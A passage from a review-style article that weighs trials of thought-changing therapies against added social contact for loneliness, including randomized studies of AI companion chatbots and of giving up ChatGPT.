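Most of these treatments relied on human professionals or volunteers. If the benefit depended on being in the same room, they might work poorly through a screen. Masi and colleagues compared programmes that used a phone or computer with those that didn't. In the non-randomized comparisons, programmes that used technology did far better, with an average effect of −1.04 against −0.21. In the randomized trials, the averages were −0.16 with technology and −0.23 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspected that people who chose the technology programmes had been more likely to improve anyway.

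Later reviews are not much more encouraging. Hansen and colleagues found mixed results or no effect for digital programmes, but they grouped together computer lessons, video calls and online support groups, which are unlikely to have the same effect. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) could include only seven randomized trials, with 580 participants in total. Its prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, was wide. For this reason, Meier and colleagues recommend treating technology as a supportive tool that needs careful tailoring.

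Home-based help appears to have a modest effect on loneliness. Chua and colleagues reviewed befriending, therapy, skills training and care for people over 50 living at home. Across eight studies with 1,356 participants, the average effect on loneliness was −0.27. SBU, a Swedish government agency that assesses evidence on health and social care, summarizes the review in *Interventions to reduce involuntary loneliness*.

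The trials of CBT are more encouraging. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues included five that compared CBT with no treatment or a delayed start, and three of those delivered it virtually to one person at a time. So a structured treatment can reach lonely people through a screen. Separate trials are needed to test whether a chatbot can provide it without a human therapist.

A one-to-one chatbot would also lack any benefit that comes from being in a group. Danvers reports that in the 280-study review, group formats had an average effect of −0.59 and individual formats −0.31, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Among the better studies in the overview of research on older people, all six that found a benefit used groups or a mixture of formats. However, Masi and colleagues had found no significant difference in the randomized trials they reviewed, where individual formats had a slightly larger average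 effect. If groups do have an advantage, some of the benefit credited to changing thoughts may come from company, because people who attend group therapy spend time with others every week.

### Comparison groups and missing studies

All 16 trials that Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues pooled compared treatment with no treatment or a waiting list, so the estimate of 0.65 may overstate what the treatments themselves achieved. Weak comparison groups can also distort rankings of interventions. If researchers test therapy against waiting lists but befriending against ordinary care or other activities, therapy will look better even if both help equally.

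Masi and colleagues also made a choice that favoured large effects. When a trial had several comparison groups, they used the one they expected to differ most from the treated group. For example, one of the student trials compared a new way of looking at loneliness with no counselling and with advice to try harder to overcome it, and they used the group that had no counselling.

Some of the evidence for changing thoughts comes from stricter tests. In the Navy trial, recruits in the comparison group attended weekly meetings on subjects such as swimming and personal hygiene, and the recruits who received CBT still did better (SMD −0.36). This is a good reason to think that CBT offers more than attention, though the effect was much smaller than the −0.60 average.

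Publication bias can also make the published average too favourable, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing. Masi and colleagues calculated that it would take 374 unpublished studies with no effect to reduce their overall result to −0.01, which is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, only about 20 would halve it. The calculation covers loneliness treatments as a whole, so it can't show whether missing studies affect some strategies more than others. Twelve of the 29 reviews that Hansen and colleagues examined didn't check for publication bias.

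### What counts as psychological treatment

Not every psychological treatment for loneliness tries to correct how people see others. According to Danvers, the category in the 280-study review covers treatments for unhelpful beliefs, watchfulness and difficult emotions, and includes mindfulness as well as CBT. Hansen and colleagues define the category even more broadly, adding social skills training and mental health education.

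Suppose the woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her takes a mindfulness course, and it makes her calmer and less lonely. Reviewers would count that as a success for psychological treatment even if she still believes her colleagues dislike her, so it would be no evidence that a chatbot should question her belief. CBT therapists also often ask people to test their beliefs by doing something, such as starting a conversation. If she tries this and makes a friend, the change in her belief and the new friendship may both have helped.

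Grouping trials by how their treatments are supposed to work could make the categories more useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* (2025) groups 35 randomized trials this way. But researchers can confirm that a treatment worked as intended only if they also check whether participants came to expect less rejection before their loneliness dropped.

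### Who took part

Many participants in loneliness trials were not especially lonely. Only three of the 25 trials that Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues reviewed required a minimum loneliness score. The older trials often recruited people for other reasons, such as breast cancer or arthritis. The Navy researchers chose recruits with high scores for depression or stress. Someone who is barely lonely has little room to improve, so these trials may underestimate how much a treatment could help very lonely people.

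Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found larger effects in trials whose participants were lonelier at the start. Each extra point on the 20-to-80 scale was associated with an increase of 0.04 in the standardized effect, so a ten-point difference would correspond to 0.4. However, trials of very lonely people may differ in other ways, and a narrower spread of scores can make the same improvement look larger. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* concludes that it is still unclear whom the interventions help most. It would therefore be premature to design a companion AI on the assumption that its loneliest users will benefit most.

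Differences between participants also undermine the ranking of strategies. Most trials compare one treatment with little or no treatment, so a meta-analysis has to compare strategies indirectly, across trials with different people. In the 2011 analysis, all three randomized trials in young adults tested ways of changing thoughts. Women were a minority in three of the four trials of that strategy, but in only two of the other sixteen. Masi and colleagues also found that treatments worked less well in trials with more women. The apparent advantage of changing thoughts could therefore partly reflect who took part, and four trials are too few to separate the two explanations. Larger reviews reduce this problem but don't remove it. A more direct test would randomly assign similar lonely people either to a treatment that changes how they think or to one that gives them more contact.

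## Trials that compare changing thoughts with adding contact

Few trials directly compare changing thoughts with adding contact. The closest ones compare a structured treatment with friendly calls, so everyone gets someone to talk to but only some people learn anything new. The structured treatments usually do better than the calls, though sometimes only slightly. Other trials compare two kinds of therapy, or compare company with no help. But in one trial, phone calls from sympathetic strangers helped by themselves. Treatments that aim to change thoughts also often ask people to try something with other people.

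### Planned activities or friendly calls

Therapists first used behavioural activation to treat depression. People who feel low tend to do less, which leaves them with fewer chances to feel better. A coach therefore helps them choose activities they value, plan when to do them and deal with obstacles. *Modifying Behavioral Activation to Reduce Social Isolation and Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Pepin, Stevens and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for lonely people. A woman who can no longer drive might plan to ring someone from her old choir on Wednesday to ask for a lift to the next rehearsal, then tell her coach the following week how it went.

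Choi and colleagues tested this treatment in the United States with 89 lonely, homebound older adults who received home-delivered meals. Participants had a weekly video call of up to an hour for five or six weeks. The behavioural activation group reviewed how they spent their days, chose goals, made specific plans and discussed what had worked, according to *Digital Intergenerational Program to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation Among Older Adults*. Their coaches had no clinical training beyond a one-day course and regular supervision. The comparison group received friendly video visits, which the trial's registry entry on MedPath describes as support through "good listening and provision of genuine regard".

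*Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* reports that the people who made plans were less lonely than the others at six and twelve weeks. Kwok, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults*, put the difference at about half a standard deviation. Bruce, Pepin and colleagues (2021), in *One Year Impact on Social Connectedness for Homebound Older Adults*, reinterviewed 64 of the 89 participants after a year and found a smaller but continuing benefit. Both groups had regular conversations with someone kind, so company alone can't explain the difference.

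Kwok and colleagues ran a much larger trial of their own in Hong Kong, with 1,151 people aged 65 or over. All were lonely and poor, lived alone and had no internet at home. Volunteers aged 50 to 70, who were lonely themselves, rang them twice a week for four weeks, for half an hour at a time. The volunteers used behavioural activation with one group and taught another mindfulness, meaning skills for noticing and accepting what one feels in the present. They befriended the third group, chatting about the weather, television or the news. Average loneliness on the 20-to-80 scale changed as follows:

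| Type of call | At the start | 4 weeks | 3 months | Fall over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 50.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 1.5 |
| Mindfulness | 51.6 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 2.2 |
| Befriending | 51.5 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 0.7 |

The published advantage of behavioural activation over befriending at three months is 1.96 points, with an interval from 0.77 to 3.16. This compares the groups' scores at three months, but the behavioural activation group had started 1.1 points lower. Its score fell only about 0.85 points more than the befriending group's. Mindfulness, which started level with befriending, has an advantage of nearly 1.6 points. At four weeks, when the calls had just ended, neither the behavioural activation group nor the mindfulness group was significantly less lonely than the befriending group.

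Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*, followed the same people for a year and adjusted for their starting scores. Both structured treatments had an advantage over befriending of about 0.7 points, which is less than the difference made by answering one item one step lower. By then 61% of participants had dropped out: 59% of the behavioural activation group, 70% of the mindfulness group and 50% of the befriended group. If people who weren't benefiting were more likely to leave, the results would make the structured treatments look better than they were. Among participants who had kept to the programme, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

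People were also more likely to keep up with the friendly calls. In the befriended group, 77% completed at least six of the eight calls, compared with 63% for behavioural activation and 48% for mindfulness, although pandemic restrictions had delayed the mindfulness calls.

Together, the two trials suggest that making plans adds something to friendly conversation, but the larger one suggests it adds little. Lockdowns may have made behavioural activation less effective in Hong Kong, since there was less to do and fewer people to see. The quality of the coaching may matter too. *Additional File 4*, a set of tables on trials in people with mental health conditions, includes a Quebec trial in which 59 adults with depressive symptoms followed a behavioural activation manual or an exercise programme largely on their own, or were assigned to a waiting group. After eight weeks, loneliness had fallen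 by 6.0 points in the behavioural activation group and 4.2 points in the waiting group. The difference was not significant, but with about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been.

### Therapy over the internet

Käll and colleagues in Sweden developed a CBT programme for loneliness that people work through online, with regular feedback from a therapist. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* (Seewer, Skoko and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two trials of it. In the first, participants ended up 0.77 standard deviations less lonely than people on a waiting list. Their loneliness had fallen further two years later, though some of that could be ordinary recovery.

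The second trial compared the CBT programme with a waiting list and with interpersonal therapy, which works on relationship problems such as conflicts and losses. According to *Interventions to Reduce Loneliness in Community-Living Older Adults*, it included 170 lonely adults with an average age of 47.5, of whom 61 were lost to follow-up by four months. CBT reduced loneliness by 0.71 standard deviations more than the waiting list and 0.53 more than interpersonal therapy. Interpersonal therapy did not reduce loneliness significantly more than waiting.

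This is one of the few trials in which lonely people received two different therapies in the same format. Interpersonal therapy, which concentrated on relationships, did little, while CBT, which questioned thoughts and changed habits, had a clear effect. However, the researchers had developed the CBT programme themselves, specifically for loneliness, and they may have been better at delivering it. Interpersonal therapy also isn't the same as adding contact. It had no significant effect on loneliness in another trial, listed in *Additional File 4*, in which 181 prisoners with depression received usual care, either alone or with twenty group sessions. But prisoners have little freedom to change their relationships.

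Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, tested an extended German version called SOLUS-D with 243 adults, who had been lonely for more than eleven years on average. The course lasts ten weeks and has nine modules of about 50 minutes each. Participants who took it ended up 0.57 standard deviations less lonely than those on the waiting list. They also avoided social situations less and were less sensitive to rejection, but their social networks had not grown any more than those of the waiting list group.

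So people became less lonely without knowing more people, as one would expect if the course changed how they saw, or behaved with, the people already in their lives. But Seewer and colleagues measured loneliness and sensitivity to rejection at the same two points, so they can't tell which changed first. The waiting group received the course after ten weeks, so there was no untreated group for comparison after that.

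Some of the benefit may also have come from contact with the coaches. Half of those who took the course received a weekly personal message from a coach, who commented on their work and answered questions. The others received standard automated messages. The coached group ended up 0.42 standard deviations less lonely than the automated group. The automated group ended up 0.34 standard deviations less lonely than the waiting list, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. A coach's interest may be comforting in itself. It may also keep people working, since the typical coached participant spent 451 minutes in the programme, compared with 292 for the typical participant who received automated messages.

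In the largest trial of this kind, described by Floyd and colleagues, 688 US soldiers took an eight-session course in social resilience, which covered the habits of mindreading and of noticing only what confirms one's fears. They became significantly less lonely compared with 450 soldiers who took a different course. Both groups had a course to attend and comrades to talk to, so extra company is an unlikely explanation. The course evidently helped, but with more than 1,100 participants even a very small difference would have been statistically significant, so the benefit may have been small.

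### Inside a course of CBT

*The development of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy (CBT) for chronic loneliness in children* describes how therapists try to change thoughts in a course for young people. The course starts with an assessment, in which the therapist asks about the young person's loneliness and early experiences, then about home, education, health, sleep, hobbies and social media, and they agree on three goals.

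Next, they work out together what is keeping this person lonely. One teenager may stay silent in class because he expects people to laugh, while another may drop friends at the first disappointment. The therapist explains how loneliness works, and they base a treatment plan on what they found.

The therapist then teaches how thoughts, actions, physical feelings and emotions affect one another. The therapist and the young person identify the negative interpretations and unhelpful habits that keep the loneliness going, and the young person tries out different behaviour to see what happens, starting in the session. Adults taking SOLUS-D do similar work with exercises and a diary, and also practise mindfulness and self-compassion, according to *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*.

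A common tool at this stage is the thought record. Suppose a man texts an old friend to suggest coffee, and three days later she still hasn't answered. His record might look like this:

| Step | What he writes |
|---|---|
| What happened | I texted her on Monday. It's Thursday and I've heard nothing. |
| Thought | She did not answer, so she is tired of me. I'm 80% sure. |
| Evidence for it | She cancelled dinner last month. |
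| Evidence against it | She suggested a new date for the dinner herself. She has just started a new job. She has always been slow to answer texts. |
| Another reading | She saw the text at work, meant to answer and forgot. I'm now 45% sure that she's tired of me. |
| Test | I'll ring her and suggest coffee on Saturday. If she's tired of me, she'll make an excuse and won't offer another day. |

He does not count how rejected he feels as evidence. In the survey by Floyd and colleagues, one statement gives "I know because I feel it" as a person's reason for believing that others reject them, which is the mistake he is avoiding.

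A friend who was tired of him probably wouldn't answer, but friends who like him often don't answer either, so the silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that before sending the text he would have put the chance that she was tired of him at 10%. Suppose 80% of friends who are tired of someone would leave such a text unanswered for three days, and so would 40% of friends who aren't. Out of 100 friends like her, 8 would be tired of him and silent, and 36 would be silent but not tired of him. The silence should therefore raise his estimate from 10% to 18% (8 out of 44). These figures are invented, but they show how he could be right to treat the silence as evidence and still be far too sure that she is tired of him.

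The phone call is a better test because a friend who has had enough of him will probably respond differently from one who forgot to answer. He writes his prediction down first so that he can't change it afterwards. If she says Saturday is impossible but Tuesday would be lovely, the prediction was wrong. Opening with "You're probably too busy" would be a mistake, because it makes it easy for her to refuse and leaves him unsure why she did.

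She may really be tired of him. If she makes an excuse and offers no other day, his original thought is more likely to be true, and he will need help deciding whether to ask her what is wrong or put more effort into other friendships. Researchers have paid too little attention to the possibility that such thoughts are accurate. *A life less lonely* (Mann, Bone and colleagues, 2017) reviewed trials of ways to change thoughts in people with mental health problems, and none of the researchers had measured beforehand whether participants' thinking was biased. If some participants already saw their situation accurately, including them in the results may have hidden a larger benefit for the others.

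### Why the two approaches overlap

A reviewer would classify the man's exercise as changing thoughts, but it ends with a phone call to a friend and perhaps coffee. The change of mind and the contact also make each other more likely, because he rang only once he was less sure what she would say, and ringing changed his mind further.

Behavioural activation, which looks like a method for adding contact, overlaps with CBT in the same way. The Hong Kong volunteers also tried to change the negative thinking that kept people inactive. Finley and Schaefer note that in the trial by Choi and colleagues, coaches helped people overcome obstacles that included maladaptive social cognition.

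Even mindfulness may lead to more contact, although the mindfulness calls taught people to notice and accept their feelings, not to go out and meet anyone. Tang and colleagues measured how socially connected participants were on a scale from 0 to 30. After six months, the mindfulness group scored 1.2 points higher than the befriended group, and the behavioural activation group scored 0.85 points higher. Reduced isolation accounted for 18% of the effect of mindfulness on loneliness and 13.5% of the effect of behavioural activation, which is too little to support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that both treatments work mainly by reducing isolation.

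The choice between changing thoughts and adding contact is therefore partly a false one. The treatments with the best results tend to give people both a reason to approach someone and a way to learn from what happens. A companion AI that helped someone fill in a thought record but never mentioned phoning a friend would leave the belief untested, and if it only told them to see friends more, it would do nothing to make the call seem worthwhile. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers could assign lonely people to thought records alone, planned invitations alone, or both.

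### When company alone helped

A trial by Kahlon and colleagues is a counterexample to the idea that company does little. During the pandemic, they recruited 240 people in the United States through Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people at home. Trained lay callers, who focused on empathy, phoned participants every weekday for the first week. Participants could then reduce the calls to two or three a week until the end of the fourth week. The comparison group received only assessment calls. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports that the programme reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety.

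*Additional File 4* gives figures for 58 participants with symptoms of depression. On a scale from 3 to 9, average loneliness fell from 8.2 to 6.7 among those who received the calls and stayed at about 8.0 among the others, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial and the reviewers had serious concerns about the quality of the analysis, but there is no good reason to dismiss it.

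Different comparison groups explain part of the apparent conflict with the other trials. Kahlon and colleagues compared friendly calls with almost nothing, while the trials of behavioural activation compared it with friendly calls. Friendly calls can help more than almost nothing and still help less than behavioural activation, which combines company with a plan. In the Hong Kong trial, the group that received friendly calls was also significantly less lonely at four weeks than at the start.

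When loneliness was measured could explain more of the difference between the trials' results. Kahlon and colleagues measured it just as the calls ended. In Hong Kong, the befriended group's improvement was no longer statistically significant two months after the calls stopped, while the other two groups' improvements were still significant. Friendly calls may relieve loneliness mainly while they continue. That would be a serious weakness in a four-week programme, but less of one in a companion that is available indefinitely.

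The participants may also have had little company. Many people who rely on delivered meals can't easily go out, and the pandemic kept visitors away. Someone who has hardly spoken to anyone all week can feel lonely without misreading other people. One of the three questions on the scale is about how often people lack companionship, which a regular caller provides.

Finally, the calls may have unintentionally changed how some participants thought. A man who believes that nobody wants to talk to him could start to doubt it when a stranger calls every day and remembers what he said yesterday. If so, it may matter that the caller was a person who had chosen to call.

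Joo and colleagues (2025) compared peer support with social calls for 149 older Americans with depressive symptoms, in a trial also listed in *Additional File 4*. One group had eight weekly hour-long phone meetings with a peer supporter, and the other had eight weekly 45-minute social calls from trained callers who were not peers. After a year, loneliness had fallen by 10.4 points with peer support and 6.2 points with social calls. The groups did not differ significantly at any point, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage for peer support. It also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups could have happened anyway.

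Being in a group may work differently, because members can come to feel they belong. In a British trial from the same tables, 89 women with symptoms of postnatal depression either wrote songs together online for an hour a week or were put on a waiting list. After six weeks, loneliness had fallen from 7.5 to 5.8 on the 3-to-9 scale among the songwriters and from 7.3 to 6.8 in the waiting group. The difference was still the same four weeks after the sessions ended.

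Groups 4 Health tries to build belonging by teaching people why relationships and group memberships matter and helping them strengthen their own. It is based on the theory that people get part of their identity and self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Mann and colleagues report that it reduced loneliness in students with disturbed mood, but many dropped out. A fair test would compare it with a group that met just as often for a different purpose, since company alone may account for some of the benefit.

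Simply providing a companion is less reliable. In another trial that Mann and colleagues describe, people with severe mental health problems received €20 to spend on going out, and researchers also matched some of them with a volunteer. Both groups became less lonely, but the volunteer made no additional difference. The researchers suspected the pressure to befriend a stranger within a fixed period had interfered. An earlier review suggested that most of the benefits of befriending come after the first year, and most of these trials lasted less than a year.

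## Randomized trials of using, or giving up, AI conversation

Friendly calls from a stranger can relieve loneliness, at least while they continue, and several research groups have tested whether conversation with an AI can do the same. People usually feel less lonely right after a friendly chat. But in two- and three-week trials, chatbot users ended up about as lonely as people who had kept a one-line journal or played word games. A five-month trial found a lasting benefit, though its chatbot came with a structured programme. In another trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

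### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report the best-known experiments, most of which tested a single 15-minute session. In one, online workers spent the time chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, texting another worker, watching YouTube or sitting without any device. A further group chatted with Jessie after the researchers had told them it was a person. Before and after, everyone answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment. Average scores on the 100-point scale changed as follows:

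| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Texting another worker | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting without a device | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

This experiment is the source of the claim that AI companions relieve loneliness as well as people do. The two averages are close, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that either kind of conversation could have reduced loneliness by about six points more than the other, which is nearly the whole effect. The 3.7-point advantage over YouTube is uncertain for the same reason, with an interval from about −1 to 8. The human partner was also a stranger whom the software had found within a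 minute, so the experiment did not compare a chatbot with a friend.

The larger drop among people who thought Jessie was human is hard to interpret. Only 37% of those told she was human believed it, and De Freitas and colleagues excluded the rest, so the remaining 32 people may have differed from the other groups despite random assignment.

A later experiment with 1,381 people gives much firmer evidence that the style of conversation matters. Everyone spent 15 minutes with GPT-4, but the model's instructions varied between groups. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when it acted as a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. A version that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. The companion's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, so the benefit can't have come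 just from having something to do on a screen.

De Freitas and colleagues think the companion reduced loneliness mainly because it made people feel heard. Participants rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and the averages were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited version. These ratings accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than ratings of how well the chatbot performed. But people rated the chatbot and their loneliness at the same time, so someone who simply enjoyed the chat might have given more favorable answers to both. The explanation is plausible, but a separate experiment is needed to test it.

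People could also have reported an improvement because they were asked about loneliness twice. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited version. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that talking about oneself and being distracted do not explain the effect on their own.

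### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues also had people chat for 15 minutes a day for a week with an improved version of the chatbot Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. A comparison group only answered the loneliness questions once a day, which took less than 90 seconds. 314 chatbot users and 362 people in the comparison group completed all seven days.

Chatting reduced loneliness each day, from an average of 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. From one day to the next, however, the chatbot users' loneliness fell by about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for people who only answered the questions. Most of each day's relief had therefore gone by the next day, and the chatbot users showed no more lasting improvement than the others.

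De Freitas and colleagues report that the chatbot did about five points better than the comparison condition. But they compared scores taken straight after a chat with the other group's only score of the day. The scores from before each chat would have been a fairer comparison, because they show how lonely people were when they had not just been talking to the chatbot. The journal version describes the results more cautiously than the earlier paper, as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

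Momentary relief can still be worth having. Someone who dreads the evenings might reasonably want a 15-minute conversation that makes each one easier. But nobody measured how long the relief lasted, and it would matter to that person whether it was ten minutes or the whole evening.

### Two weeks with a peer, a chatbot or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Everyone used Discord, a messaging app, and completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the two weeks began and the day after they ended.

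Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. For a student who started at 40 on the 20-to-80 scale, that would be about 3.6 points with a peer and 0.8 with the chatbot.

Students' mood was less negative after a chat with Sam than after writing in the journal. But Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that these improvements in mood didn't add up to a greater sense of belonging.

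Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, but it still expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy is unlikely to explain why it failed. The students, however, expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because being useful to someone makes them feel that they matter. This would also fit the weak results of befriending schemes, where most of the support goes one way. But Li and colleagues didn't vary how much support the students could give, so the idea remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it with a chatbot that talks about troubles of its own, although users would know that the troubles were invented.

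*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that peers may also provide support by connecting people to wider social networks. For example, a new student can invite another to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, so some may have gained a lasting acquaintance. Metko, who summarized the trial in a newsletter, reports that students with a human partner were more than twice as likely as those with Sam to keep chatting on Discord during the following week.

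Two features of the trial favoured the peers. The pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, so their advantage may not have come from the texting alone. The loneliness scale is mainly about relationships with people, so students who had just met someone new had an obvious reason to answer differently. Meeting someone new is a real improvement in a student's social life, so this isn't really a flaw. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from Sam. Still, the results make it unlikely that a supportive chatbot is as good for new students as another new student.

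The peer condition also tests added contact fairly directly. Nobody taught these students to question their thoughts, yet they became less lonely than students who kept a journal. This is better evidence for contact than the two trials of internet access that Masi and colleagues had to rely on. But Li and colleagues supplied a partner who had agreed to reply, which a companion AI doesn't do when it advises a student to text someone.

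### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion app. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness on day 7, 14 or 21. They also did not differ significantly on a separate scale of social health, which covers satisfaction with friends and family and a sense of belonging.

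The groups did differ in how much they wanted someone to talk to, support and company "right now", which participants rated from 1 to 5. Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the people playing word games. The difference was similar on day 14, but by day 21 there was no significant difference. If chatbots dulled the motive to seek people out, Replika users should have wanted company less, so this result counts against that prediction.

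However, it is only weak evidence against it. Even the higher average means wanting company only "a little", and people who want company don't necessarily arrange to see anyone. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the scale as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't specify whose company, so some users may have wanted to chat with Replika again.

The participants' own accounts of the chatbot's effects were also unreliable. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no better than other users'. A company that asked satisfied users whether its companion had improved their social lives could therefore get an encouraging answer even if nothing had changed.

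Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 155 people who finished, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. They had also asked Replika users not to disclose sensitive or identifying information, which may have kept the conversations shallower than those of people who download the app to confide in someone. Few participants seem to have wanted a companion. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users had continued chatting for at least a few days, while 62% of those assigned word games had continued with them.

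### Five months of Replika for very lonely students

Lu and Guo obtained a much more favourable result with the same app. They randomly assigned 120 Chinese college students with severe loneliness to use Replika or receive the usual campus support. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that the Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. They were also less socially anxious and more confident in social situations.

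The two groups started with similar loneliness scores, and random assignment makes ordinary recovery an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the comparison is a problem because the groups may have received different amounts of support. Students in the Replika group followed a detailed plan in which they regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it about their experiences, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies. The other students attended mental health events, and the researchers encouraged their teachers to talk to them more. These students also had access to counselling for five months, but some may never have used it.

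The trial suggests that a structured programme delivered through Replika can help more than ordinary campus support, but it can't show whether the companionship, the regular self-examination or simply having a plan was responsible. Researchers could test this by giving one group the plan with Replika, another the same plan with a workbook, and a third Replika with no plan. The improvement in social confidence hints that more than companionship was involved, but students may also have felt they were supposed to improve because they knew they were in the group with the new technology.

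### Giving up AI for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how giving up AI affects people's social lives. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

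During the two weeks, loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for longer, by 0.10 standard deviations, or about one point on the 20-to-80 scale. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives an interval from −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. This group also reported more social support and saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations). Their time spent working did not change significantly.

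Zhao and colleagues think AI had been replacing small occasions for contact. Someone who would once have asked her mother for a recipe, or a colleague for ideas, had been asking ChatGPT instead. In written answers at the end, 8% of the group mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned more free time or being more present in conversations. But about as many people reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement.

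Displacement, meaning that time with AI takes the place of time with people, is a reasonable explanation. But if it were the cause, the people who spent the most time with AI each day should have gained the most from stopping, and Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern. People who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people for help.

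Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for longer was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other. They said they were still using AI less, but records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference in use. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, including 76% of those who had abstained for two weeks and 66% of the others. This difference in response rates could have affected the result, though it is hard to say in which direction.

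This trial is only indirect evidence about companion AI. 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A fifth of participants had never used AI socially. Most participants therefore had little AI companionship to lose. Someone who talks to a companion every night might be lonelier without it, as the replacement prediction implies, or might start calling friends. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that a person attached to a companion might well refuse.

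The trial suggests that an AI can reduce human contact without ever acting as a friend. This matters for the general assistants that most people use for companionship. If a developer removed all the warmth from such an assistant, it might still make people a little lonelier by answering questions they used to ask each other.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in when researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured it within minutes of a chat, and Li and colleagues a day after the last one. The same people can benefit in the short term with little or no lasting effect. Sam improved students' mood after each chat but didn't make them less lonely at the end of two weeks, and Jessie's users felt better every day but were nearly as lonely again the next day.

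Results for journaling support this explanation because journaling was the comparison at both time scales. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a report on a seminar by De Freitas, says a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did. Li and colleagues found no such advantage after two weeks. The chatbots and journaling tasks weren't identical, but the difference in timing is the most obvious reason for the different results. The measures also differed. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, while the UCLA scale in its usual form measures how often they feel lonely.

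Li and colleagues gave the questionnaire only a day after the routine ended, when the peers' effect was still clear, so they probably did not measure too late to detect an effect of the AI. Friendly phone calls seem to work mainly while they continue, but in the American trial of daily calls, loneliness was lower as the calls ended. If an AI's company worked in the same way, students should still have been less lonely on day 15.

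Timing can't explain the five-month benefit that Lu and Guo found; the comparison group and the structured plan are more likely explanations. Comparison groups also affected the size of the short-term results. Sitting alone without a device made people lonelier by nearly five points, so a chatbot could have beaten it without reducing loneliness. A bot that will discuss only grammar and arithmetic for 15 minutes is also a poor comparison, because it is probably irritating. Word games and a journal are better comparisons because people may choose them on a quiet evening.

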